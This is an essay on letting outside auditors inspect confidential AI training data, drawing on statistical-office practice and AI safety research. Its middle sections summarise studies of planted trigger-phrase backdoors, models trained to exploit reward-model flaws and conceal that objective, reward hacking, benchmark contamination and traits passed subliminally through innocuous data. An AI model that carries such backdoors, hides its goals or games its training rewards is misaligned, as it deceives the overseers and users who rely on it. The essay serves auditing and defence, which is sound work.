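# Giving auditors access to confidential AI training data without leaking it

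## What a training corpus contains and why developers keep it secret

An AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude gets most of its knowledge, and much of its behaviour, from the data used to train it, called the training corpus. This includes web pages, books, pictures, worked examples, and people's ratings of the model's answers. The company that trained the model (the developer) holds the corpus and rarely shows it to anyone, but quite a few outsiders have good reasons to look. A regulator may want to check a developer's public account of its data, and a novelist may want to know whether her books are in the corpus. An outsider who inspects the corpus to answer a stated question like these is an auditor. The practical problem is how to give the auditor an answer without leaking the rest of the data.

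Statistical offices have worked on a similar problem for decades, because economists and medical researchers need confidential census, tax and health records. How far the offices' methods apply to a training corpus depends on what it contains and what its developer fears losing.

### From raw text to a finished corpus

The clearest view of what a training corpus contains comes from the few developers who publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and their training data. Four of the models share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 125,000 years to read it, assuming three quarters of a word per token. This size is not unusual. The corpus for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) contains 20.7 trillion tokens.

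Developers of the leading commercial models tell outsiders the size of their training data only in broad ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that European law requires, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form and have no upper limit, so the true figures could be several times larger.

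Training runs in stages, and each stage has its own data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, the developers drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage they call midtraining, and after that on long documents. The data that turns a text predictor into an assistant came last. Fine-tuning examples are sample requests with good answers for the model to imitate. Preference pairs put a better answer beside a worse one. Reinforcement-learning tasks set a problem and score the model's attempts, which shifts the model toward whatever scores well.

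People supply some of this later material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using crowd workers from outside platforms to choose between answers. Reinforcement-learning tasks have also become a serious expense. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. These tasks differ in kind from the rest of the corpus. One may consist of a software sandbox, a simulated customer and a scoring program, and an auditor who wants to know what it rewards has to study the scoring code or run the task.

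OpenAI lists its data sources as Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), its own web crawler, content from partners, private datasets from unnamed third parties, users' conversations with products such as ChatGPT, and work that professionals produce for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a similar list and adds physical texts that the company acquired. Both companies also use synthetic data, which AI models generate. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's corpus are synthetic, and the team did not check most of that text for correctness. An auditor who traces synthetic text to its source will find another model, whose own corpus may also be secret.

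Developers cut much of the raw data they collect, and an auditor with only a list of sources would see none of those decisions. The K2 Team filtered web pages by language and address, removed personal identifiers and duplicates, and used three automatic classifiers to grade the quality of 7.75 billion documents. About 15 percent of the tokens received the top grade. The team also searched for questions from the benchmarks used to test models, because training on them inflates a model's scores. It had removed 88,625 documents containing such questions when it compiled its figures, with two datasets still to finish, and it acknowledges that its search would miss paraphrased or translated questions.

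The last big choice is the data mixture, the share of the corpus that comes from each source. The K2 Team compared a web-heavy mix (36.8 percent web text, 4.1 percent instruction-style examples) with an instruction-heavy one (23.0 percent web text, 13.1 percent instruction-style examples). In a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix scored higher, averaging 40.5 across 13 benchmarks against 36.6. The team also trained 33 small models on each mix, fitted curves to their errors and extrapolated to a model of about 31 billion parameters. They predicted that the web-heavy mix would score higher at that size, 57.4 against 55.1, so they chose it.

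A rival who read the final percentages would get the result of all that work without doing it, which is the usual argument for treating a mixture as a trade secret. But two points is a modest gain, and the K2 Team credits its largest gains to new and varied data and says that tuning the mix mattered less. The recipes for making synthetic text, and perhaps the names of good suppliers, may be worth more to a competitor than the percentages.

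### Why developers hide it and who wants to look

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. Meta's 2023 report on its first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion of each. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria and found no equivalent breakdown in the later Llama reports they examined. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Only three of the 41 releases met the standard for breaking down the corpus by domain. These releases come from the more open part of the industry, since the sample includes only models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and excludes those that companies keep on their own servers.

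OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 attributed the company's silence about its training data to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" (quoted in TTMS's *GPT-5 Training Data*). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) argues for outside scrutiny but accepts that companies have legitimate concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property. A less respectable motive probably plays a part too, since a developer facing copyright suits gains little by publishing a list of what it copied. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) found that the public summaries it collected do not mention the data sources now in litigation.

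Outside groups want to know different things about a training corpus. Safety evaluators want to know whether it contains test questions and whether any training task rewards the model for cheating. Anthropic investigates the second question itself, and its system card has a section on lying and "reward hacking" (getting the score without doing the task) in reinforcement-learning environments, but readers of the card can't repeat the check. Copyright holders want to know about specific works, and privacy authorities about personal details. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes privacy authorities as unable to assess whether AI trains on sensitive data. Child-protection bodies need to know whether abuse images got past the filters.

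Regulators have to decide whether the developer's paperwork is true and whether it is useful. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that European summaries exist partly so that people can exercise their copyright and data-protection rights. A ticked box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" does not help anyone do that. Some of these questions need a yes or no about one file, while others need a statistic over the whole corpus, and the danger in answering is different in each case.

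### Three kinds of leak

An inspection can expose a fact about one person or one document. Anthropic, for example, may train on the chats of users who allow it or who send feedback with the thumbs buttons. If an auditor searches for a name and finds a conversation in which that person asks about an illness, the search has violated the person's privacy and taught the auditor almost nothing about the corpus as a whole. Defences against this kind of leak suppress or blur results that depend on a single record and release totals. Copyright is an exception because an author wants to know whether the corpus contains a particular book, which is a fact about a single document.

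Competitive secrets (the mixture, the filters, the suppliers) need nearly the opposite treatment from individual records. A mixture is a set of totals, so an auditor could publish it without revealing a sentence of the corpus and still help a rival. Blurring single records wouldn't prevent this, so the protection has to come from limits on who may ask questions, what they may ask and who hears the answers.

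In early 2026, attackers used a poisoned version of an open-source library to break into Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), they may have taken the training methods of leading developers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The attackers also stole personal data, which led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The breach is a warning for audits because the material escaped through a contractor, and every extra party that holds a copy gives attackers another way in.

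A training corpus can also contain hazardous content, which people could use to cause harm. The standard example is information about biological weapons. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions to test it, in a setup that hid the questions even from Anthropic. Both sides used harmless public stand-ins, but they were rehearsing for tests with secrets about bioweapons. The dangerous material in such tests belongs to the evaluator, but a corpus can contain similar material. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor then offers little protection, because one reading by the wrong person may be enough to enable harm, so the safest course is for no human to read the material.

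Filtering does not solve this problem. The K2 Team logged every line it deleted as benchmark contamination, which is good practice and lets others check the work. But if a developer kept the same kind of log while filtering out weapons research, the log would gather that research in one place.

### The Five Safes

Statistical offices organise their defences with a frame known as the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to the beginning of 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a proposal for a facility where academics could analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. The proposal split the problem into four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. The fifth, data, had joined them by 2008, and the name came in the early 2010s from a researcher in New Zealand. Each "safe"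 amounts to a question that the data custodian, the body that holds the records, has to answer before it grants access:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and worthwhile use of the data?
- Safe people: do the users have the skill and training to handle the data properly, and will they follow the rules?
- Safe settings: how much protection do the room, the computers and the network provide?
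- Safe data: is there enough detail for the project to work, and no more than it needs?
- Safe outputs: could the results give away something confidential?

Green and Ritchie treat the Five Safes as scales with no pass mark. Strength on one scale makes up for weakness on another. A custodian can publish a survey on the open internet if it first anonymises the records heavily. It can also remove only the names and leave the rest of the survey almost intact, provided it admits only trained users to an isolated facility where staff review every result. The framework guarantees nothing by itself, and Green and Ritchie call it meaningless for an organisation to declare itself "Five Safes compliant".

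The framework is attractive for training corpora because it offers an option between publishing the data and refusing all access. A developer who objects that its data is too sensitive to release has given a reason not to publish it on the open internet, but no reason to prevent three vetted people from running an agreed set of searches in a locked room.

### Where the census comparison strains

Green and Ritchie confine their paper to the public sector and to research uses, and they set AI modelling aside because it raises different challenges. Some of the difficulty comes from the data holder's motives. A census office protects the people in its data, and if a researcher finds something embarrassing in the unemployment figures, it mostly embarrasses somebody else. An AI developer has users to protect too, but it is also protecting its market position and its defence in court, and it may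 be the party under suspicion.

The UK Data Service, which runs a secure laboratory for researchers, describes safe projects as ones that the data owners approve for the public good. If a developer counts as the data owner, it gets to decide whether auditors can investigate it. Beers and Toner found a mild form of this problem in the remote-query software they studied, which had so far given the company the right to approve or deny every research question. They suggest legislation as a backstop for research that a company would prefer to decline.

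Removing sensitive details to make data safe is also a problem for auditors. A census office can strip out names because economists don't need them, but an auditor looking for a pirated novel or a leaked medical file needs the raw text, since blurring it would destroy the evidence. The auditor also has to allow for the possibility that the AI company might substitute a cleaner dataset before the audit, which a census office has little reason to do.

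The mismatch I would expect to catch people out is in the outputs.

Statistical offices exist to publish totals, so their checkers look for small counts that might identify a person. A table showing what percentage of a corpus came from each source has no small counts, so a checker trained in census work would readily approve it.

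## What inspecting the data can and cannot reveal

The surest way to keep a data mixture from leaking is to withhold it from auditors who don't need it. An auditor checking whether the corpus contains a particular novel, for example, doesn't need to know what percentage of the data comes from each source. Even auditors who do need those percentages don't need to read anyone's chat logs. How much access to grant therefore depends on what the auditor is trying to find out, and the main choice is between searching the whole corpus and reading a random sample.

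### Finding one work

A sample is nearly useless for finding a single book. If a novel appears once among a billion documents, a random sample of a million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. The auditor needs to search the whole dataset, which existing software can do. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that finds exact passages in internet-scale text collections. EleutherAI and OpenMined, two nonprofits, have tried searching a private corpus. In such a search, the auditor supplies a passage and needs only a yes or no in return, perhaps with a count.

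A match may come from a quotation rather than the original source. *Infini-gram mini* traces some test questions found in web text to blogs and papers that quote them as examples. A novel's famous first line could likewise come from a review, so matches to several passages from the middle of the book are better evidence that the developer copied all of it. The auditor also has to decide which version of the data to search. If a filter removed the book before training, the finished corpus won't contain it even though the developer once had a copy.

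### Measuring a topic

An auditor can estimate the share of a corpus that concerns some topic from a random sample, and the size of the corpus hardly affects the accuracy. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 documents at random and finds that 500 are about virology. The estimated share is 5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.4 points, whether the corpus has a million documents or a billion. The auditor (or a program both sides trust) has to draw the sample, since a developer could pick a flattering one. Because data mixtures are usually measured in tokens, the auditor should give longer documents more weight before comparing the result with a developer's figures.

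Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities often want to know how much dangerous material the training data contains. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the disclosure of training data into three levels. At the minimal level, the developer lists the topics and sources it excluded and the "dual-use" topics (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) that it kept. At the substantial level, it also gives the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. Comprehensive disclosure covers the full composition of the data, the filtering methods and controlled queries of the datasets. Charnock and colleagues warn that this level could expose methods that competitors could copy or attackers could exploit. An evaluator who wants to know how much dangerous biology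 the filters missed can use the developer's estimate from the substantial level and check it with a sample of the data.

A random sample is much weaker evidence that something is absent than that it is present. If a fraction *p* of documents are of some kind, the chance that *n* random documents include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So an auditor who reads *n* random documents and finds none of that kind can say, with 95 percent confidence, that their share is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 documents the limit is 0.03 percent, which is 300,000 documents in a dataset of a billion.

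### Test questions, copied and reworded

Test questions are rare enough in training data that a small sample can easily miss them. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a training dataset, reports finding questions from nine benchmarks in 243 of about 62 million documents, or 3.9 per million. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 4 percent chance of including one. A sample of a million would probably catch a few and give a rough rate, but it wouldn't tell the auditor which questions had leaked, and so which scores to distrust.

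Searching all the training data for the exact wording of test questions takes fairly little computation. The K2 Team's tool, described in *K2-Horizon*, looks for any run of eight tokens that a document shares with a test question, then extends the match token by token. Reworded questions are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. They converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, picked out the training texts closest to each test question, and had another AI model judge whether solving one amounted to solving the other. They found equivalents for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of those in CodeForces, a harder set. No single standard cleaning method removed more than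 6.5 percent of the equivalents.

Training on these equivalents can raise benchmark scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions at about the rate they had found in the Olmo data, scores on other questions from one reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of another benchmark's test questions in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team's own checks had missed these copies, which shows that outside inspection can catch errors developers overlook. The team has since fixed the error.

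Querying the model would probably have missed reworded questions too, because tests for memorised text usually depend on matching wording. The search covered all of Olmo's later training data but only 1 percent of its pretraining data, and took two days on eight H100 chips. Searching the rest would take at most about a hundred times as much computation, which a developer with 1,600 such chips could finish in a day. The auditor would need to see only the matching pairs.

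### Planted documents

Someone who wants to tamper with a model can put documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

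The experiment only tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and gibberish may be easier to produce than a subtler effect. In a related test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Still, the number of documents needed to plant the behaviour did not grow with corpus size, so these documents would be harder to find by sampling in a larger corpus.

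Suppose 250 planted documents lie among a billion. A random sample of one million will contain 0.25 of them on average, and has a 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 percent, chance of containing at least one. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes a sample of 12 million, which one person would need about 100 working years to read at a minute per document. If the auditor reads a million documents and finds nothing, the 95 percent upper bound from the 3/*n* rule is still 3,000 planted documents, 12 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

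Even then, the reader has to recognise a planted document. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that attackers can write documents to look innocent, and that many filters that do well in small trials flag too much harmless text at full scale. Those false alarms would also expose harmless confidential documents to the auditor. A scanner that wrongly flags one document in a thousand would expose a million of them from a corpus of a billion.

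Software can read all of a smaller dataset. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor on fine-tuning jobs, some of them harmful. In one dataset only 1 percent of the examples were bad, and the auditor tended to miss them when it viewed a few examples at a time. It succeeded once other AI models had summarised every part of the dataset for it. An automated pass over a pretraining corpus is possible too, since the K2 Team has run simple classifiers over billions of documents. But the auditor usually lacks a good description of what to look for. A full search may settle the matter if the auditor has a known phrase or a suspicious source to check, but no search can establish that a dataset contains nothing bad.

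### Hidden goals

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether outsiders can discover an objective that a model learned in training. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The language model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, including by exploiting its flaws. The researchers also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the language model.

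Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. That team could only question the model through an API (a software connection), while the successful teams had the model's weights as well as the training data (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, and four teams is a small sample.

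Egler and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they gave the same AI auditor different tools. They measured how often it would rate a randomly chosen harmful model as riskier than a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The auditor scored 0.563 when it could only question the model and 0.849 when it had only the fine-tuning data. But it was still far from reliable. At a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of harmless models, it caught 23 percent of the harmful ones with the data alone and 56 percent with the full set of tools.

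Having the data also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will make sense of it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model from the Marks experiment, analyse data and examine the model's internals. It found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42 percent.

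Auditors can find some hidden behaviours without inspecting the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator try to identify them, with ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best extra tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was only 22 percent. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better.

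One of these models gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. When the investigator made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, like those in its training examples, and this revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts. The investigator had in effect read some of the training data through the model. A developer that offers access to the model instead of the data may therefore reveal more of the data than it intends.

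An auditor investigating a model's goals should mostly read the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs and the scoring code of reinforcement-learning tasks. There may not be much to read. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted behaviours with as few as 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. An auditor can study that many closely without seeing the web text or learning the data mixture.

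### Traits that a reader cannot see

Auditors can't find a problem by reading the data if the text shows no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists sometimes acquired the same trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the procedure, including a filter that removes any visible reference to the trait. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Developers who train new models on the output of their older ones may meet that condition.

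Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In one test, they trained the second model on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves. With a medium-sized add-on, the second model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about favourite animals, up from 9 percent before training. With a very small add-on, it mentioned them in 1 percent. Across their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

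Similar data produced a model that loved wolves under one setting but not under another, and no auditor could tell from the numbers alone which would happen. Among the harmful datasets that Egler and colleagues tested, their auditor caught this kind least often.

There are partial remedies. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers the trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain it, and presents another that reads the trait from the changes in the second model's weights. Both methods need access to a model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the simpler precaution of recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. An auditor could then ask for the list of source models and investigate those models.

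### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much extra access helps auditors. They trained small programs to carry out three audits, and varied how much of the target model's internals each program could see, how many queries it could make and the program's size. They use "data" to mean these queries and the model's responses, and leave access to training data for future work.

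The most useful kind of access depended on the audit. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and larger programs helped most, and access to the model's internals added little. For detecting a developer who swaps in the model's response to a different input, internals were essential, and the model's final yes-or-no predictions were useless no matter how many queries the program made. For spotting lies by language models, nearly all the benefit came from seeing the internal layer nearest the output. With that layer and 100 examples, the program scored 0.92 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, slightly better than the 0.90 it got from 3,000 examples without the layer. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. Even with full access, though, scores fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the programs had not trained on.

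Nobody has yet measured training-data access this way, but the evidence on the individual questions points to similar differences:

| Question | Access to the data | What the auditor needs to take away |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given work present? | Exact search of the whole corpus | Yes or no for several passages |
| How much concerns a topic? | Random sample of a few thousand documents | A percentage and its margin of error |
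| Did test questions get in? | Search of the whole corpus by wording and by meaning | The affected questions |
| Did someone plant documents? | Search of the whole corpus, if the auditor knows what to look for; otherwise the data cannot settle it | The suspicious documents |
| What did training teach the model to want? | Close reading of fine-tuning data and scoring code, plus tests of the model | Findings, with a few examples |
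| Does harmless-looking data carry a trait? | The data alone cannot settle it; the auditor also needs the models and training settings | The source models and test results |

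## Deciding who may look: accreditation, purposes and penalties

An auditor who can search a whole corpus or read all the fine-tuning data can see a lot of confidential material. Before allowing that, a data custodian has to decide whether the project justifies the risk and whether the people involved can be trusted, which are the first two of the Five Safes. Statistical offices in the United States and Britain have made thousands of these decisions, so their procedures are a sensible starting point for designing access for AI auditors.

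### An oath and a background check

The American system uses 37 secure laboratories, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Most are on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. An economist who wants to use one first submits a proposal through a portal that serves 16 federal statistical agencies.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject experts review each proposal, and other staff check its policy implications, the risk to confidentiality and whether the data exist. The reviewers ask whether public data would be enough, whether the applicant can finish in the time proposed, and how the work would benefit the Bureau's own programmes. The purpose must be statistical, and the Bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses.

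The government investigates applicants only after it approves their project. Applicants supply fingerprints, list their past homes, jobs and foreign travel, and attend an interview. They must have lived in the US for at least three of the past five years and belong to an institution based there. Those who pass swear an oath and receive Special Sworn Status, which makes them subject to the same penalties as Census Bureau employees. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for disclosing confidential information as a $250,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The duty of secrecy lasts for life. According to Tulane University's *ARDC Fact Sheet*, taxpayers can also sue if their tax records are leaked.

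Sworn researchers may use only the data in their approved proposal, and only for the approved research. A new line of inquiry needs a new proposal or an expansion of the old one, and no project gets more than two expansions. Staff won't release results that fall outside the approved scope. Everyone repeats the security training each year.

Getting access this way takes months, and an AI developer may well have replaced the model by then. The *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from NCSES, the federal science-statistics centre that manages the portal, counts 317 applications in 2025. Reviews took 53 days on average for one agency's data and 129 days for data from several. The background check adds at least three to four months, so a researcher should expect to wait about five or six months for one agency's data and seven or eight for data from several.

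Some applicants could not get a decision. In 2025 four agencies paused their reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets from the catalogue. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* shows that in June 2026 the education statistics agency and the tax authority's statistics division were still not accepting new applications.

### A course, a test and a public register

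Britain relies less on investigating people and more on training them. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share records, once stripped of names and other identifiers, with researchers whom the state has vetted, trained and accredited. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on changing the rules, puts the total so far at more than 6,400 accredited researchers, working in 12 secure environments on nearly 1,300 projects.

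According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), researchers applying for accreditation need a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. They take a free course on data security and on how published statistics can reveal people's identities, pass a test, and sign a declaration that they will protect the data. Their names then go on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years, and researchers must pass the test again to renew it. A beginner can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague agrees to supervise the work and take responsibility for any breach.

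Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for Research Access Service applications* estimates that ONS accreditation takes three to five weeks. The process includes no fingerprints or interview about foreign travel, which helps explain its speed.

ADR UK, a partnership that gives researchers access to government records, explains that each project needs separate approval. Staff at the secure environment first check the application against a standard form and refer difficult cases to an independent panel. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) lists five tests: public benefit, analytical merit, feasibility, protection of privacy and a completed ethical review. Panel members must declare outside interests and step aside where they have a conflict. The panel publishes its reasons for rejecting applications, and a rejected applicant can appeal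 if the panel departed from its procedures.

A researcher who misbehaves can lose accreditation. The UK Statistics Authority has proposed a longer list of grounds for this, including dishonesty in the application and carelessly letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data. The consultation closed in October 2026. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses personal information in breach of the Act also commits a criminal offence and faces up to two years in prison.

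The most useful feature of the British system for AI audits is that it accredits people in advance. If a pool of auditors were already accredited, only the project would need approval when a question came up about a particular corpus. The American system, which starts the background check after project approval, would be poorly suited to an urgent safety question.

The permitted purposes fit AI auditing less well. American sworn researchers may use census data to describe groups, but the law forbids anyone to use the data for decisions about a particular person or business, and an AI auditor usually has to reach a finding about one business. A closer parallel in the handbook is that the Census Bureau can also swear in people whom federal law requires to audit or investigate the Bureau itself. They get access because the law requires the inspection, whether or not it helps the Bureau's programmes.

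### Vetting researchers to investigate the data holder

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act was designed for outsiders who want to investigate the company that holds the data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives no general right to inspect an AI developer's training corpus, but its procedure could serve as a model for granting that access.

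Researchers apply to a national regulator, which is Ireland's for many of the largest platforms. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The researchers must also publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the platform's measures against them. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request to provide access.

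The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It then has to suggest another way to meet the researchers' need. The regulator makes the decision, and the platform doesn't choose the researchers at any stage.

This route opened on 29 October 2025. An early enforcement case concerned another rule in the same article, which entitles researchers to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025, almost two years after opening its investigation, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Even if a regulator approves a researcher within weeks, it can need years to make an uncooperative company comply.

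### Three failures

Americans answered the 1940 census under a legal promise of confidentiality. In early 1942 the Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, in some cities block by block, which the Army used in planning their removal to camps. That March, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which lifted the confidentiality rule for the duration of the war. The researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found records showing that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

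The limit on permitted uses was the control that failed. No researcher or official had to break the new law, since Congress changed those uses after people had answered. Today's law keeps census reports out of court unless the person who supplied them consents, but a later Congress could lift that protection too. Vetting individuals carefully does not prevent this. An auditor who copied a training corpus to look for leaked test questions might later receive a subpoena for it in a copyright case, regardless of the original agreement, so the surest protection is for the auditor to keep no copy.

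Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gave Donald Trump's tax returns to the *New York Times* and the tax records of thousands of very wealthy people to the news organisation ProPublica. The IRS eventually notified more than 400,000 taxpayers that the breach had affected them. Prosecutors said he had sought the job to get at Trump's returns. He used broad searches that would not look suspicious, then uploaded the files to a private website to get around the system for detecting large downloads. In January 2024 a judge gave him the maximum sentence of five years.

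The vetting did not uncover his intention, and a background check probably couldn't have, because it looks for past misconduct and he was planning a first offence. The threat of prison did not deter him either, since he believed the public ought to see the records. The easiest failure to fix was in the computer system, which let one contractor search widely and get the results out. Anyone who vets AI auditors should expect an occasional applicant who is similarly convinced that a developer's secrets should be public.

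NHS Digital, which used to hold England's national patient records, supplied data to universities, companies and health bodies under written agreements and audited some of them afterwards. A 2022 *BMJ* investigation drew on those audits and found that well-known universities and drug companies had breached their agreements but generally kept their access. Although the audits found the breaches, the penalty failed, because an organisation that expects to keep its data after a bad audit has little reason to prepare for one.

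Approving an organisation also does not specify who will handle the data. Even a custodian that approves individuals can lose track of who is using the data, as when users of UK Biobank, a health database, shared their login credentials.

### Keeping an auditor from helping a rival

A sworn census researcher mostly poses a risk to the people in the records, whereas an AI auditor can harm the audited developer just by changing jobs. Someone who has studied a developer's data mixture and filters will remember much of what they saw, and might use it at a competitor without copying a file or even meaning to. Trade secret laws can be enforced against someone who takes documents, but it is much harder to prove that a former auditor's good idea came from an audit.

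Developers already restrict outsiders who handle their confidential data. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (June 2026), for example, apply to firms that provide professional services to the company or on its behalf, though OpenAI did not write them for independent auditors. A supplier must name everyone involved at least 15 days before work starts and report any change of staff within 24 hours. It must also verify their identities and search criminal records going back seven years. None of the people named may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

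That last rule binds only individuals, so a firm could serve two labs with separate teams. It also covers only simultaneous work, so a person could finish at OpenAI on Friday and start at a rival on Monday, leaving confidentiality obligations as the only protection. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has left one job may not take certain others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for AI audits, calls for cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between auditing firms and the companies they audit. A rule for auditors should also cover moves to the audited company's competitors.

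Extending the ban from individuals to whole firms would create a different conflict of interest. An auditing firm with one client depends on that client for its income, so it has a strong incentive to please it. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 percent, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that the threshold for AI might have to be higher, or that firms could take on other kinds of work.

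One proposal would give auditors deep access to a company, including its models' internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the risk and the confidence the audit is meant to provide. To protect secrets, the company could bring auditors on site or issue them monitored laptops. It could also show the most sensitive material to only some of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The plan borrows the "clean team" from company mergers, in which a few people see the confidential files and stay out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors who leak would face contractual liability and professional sanctions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

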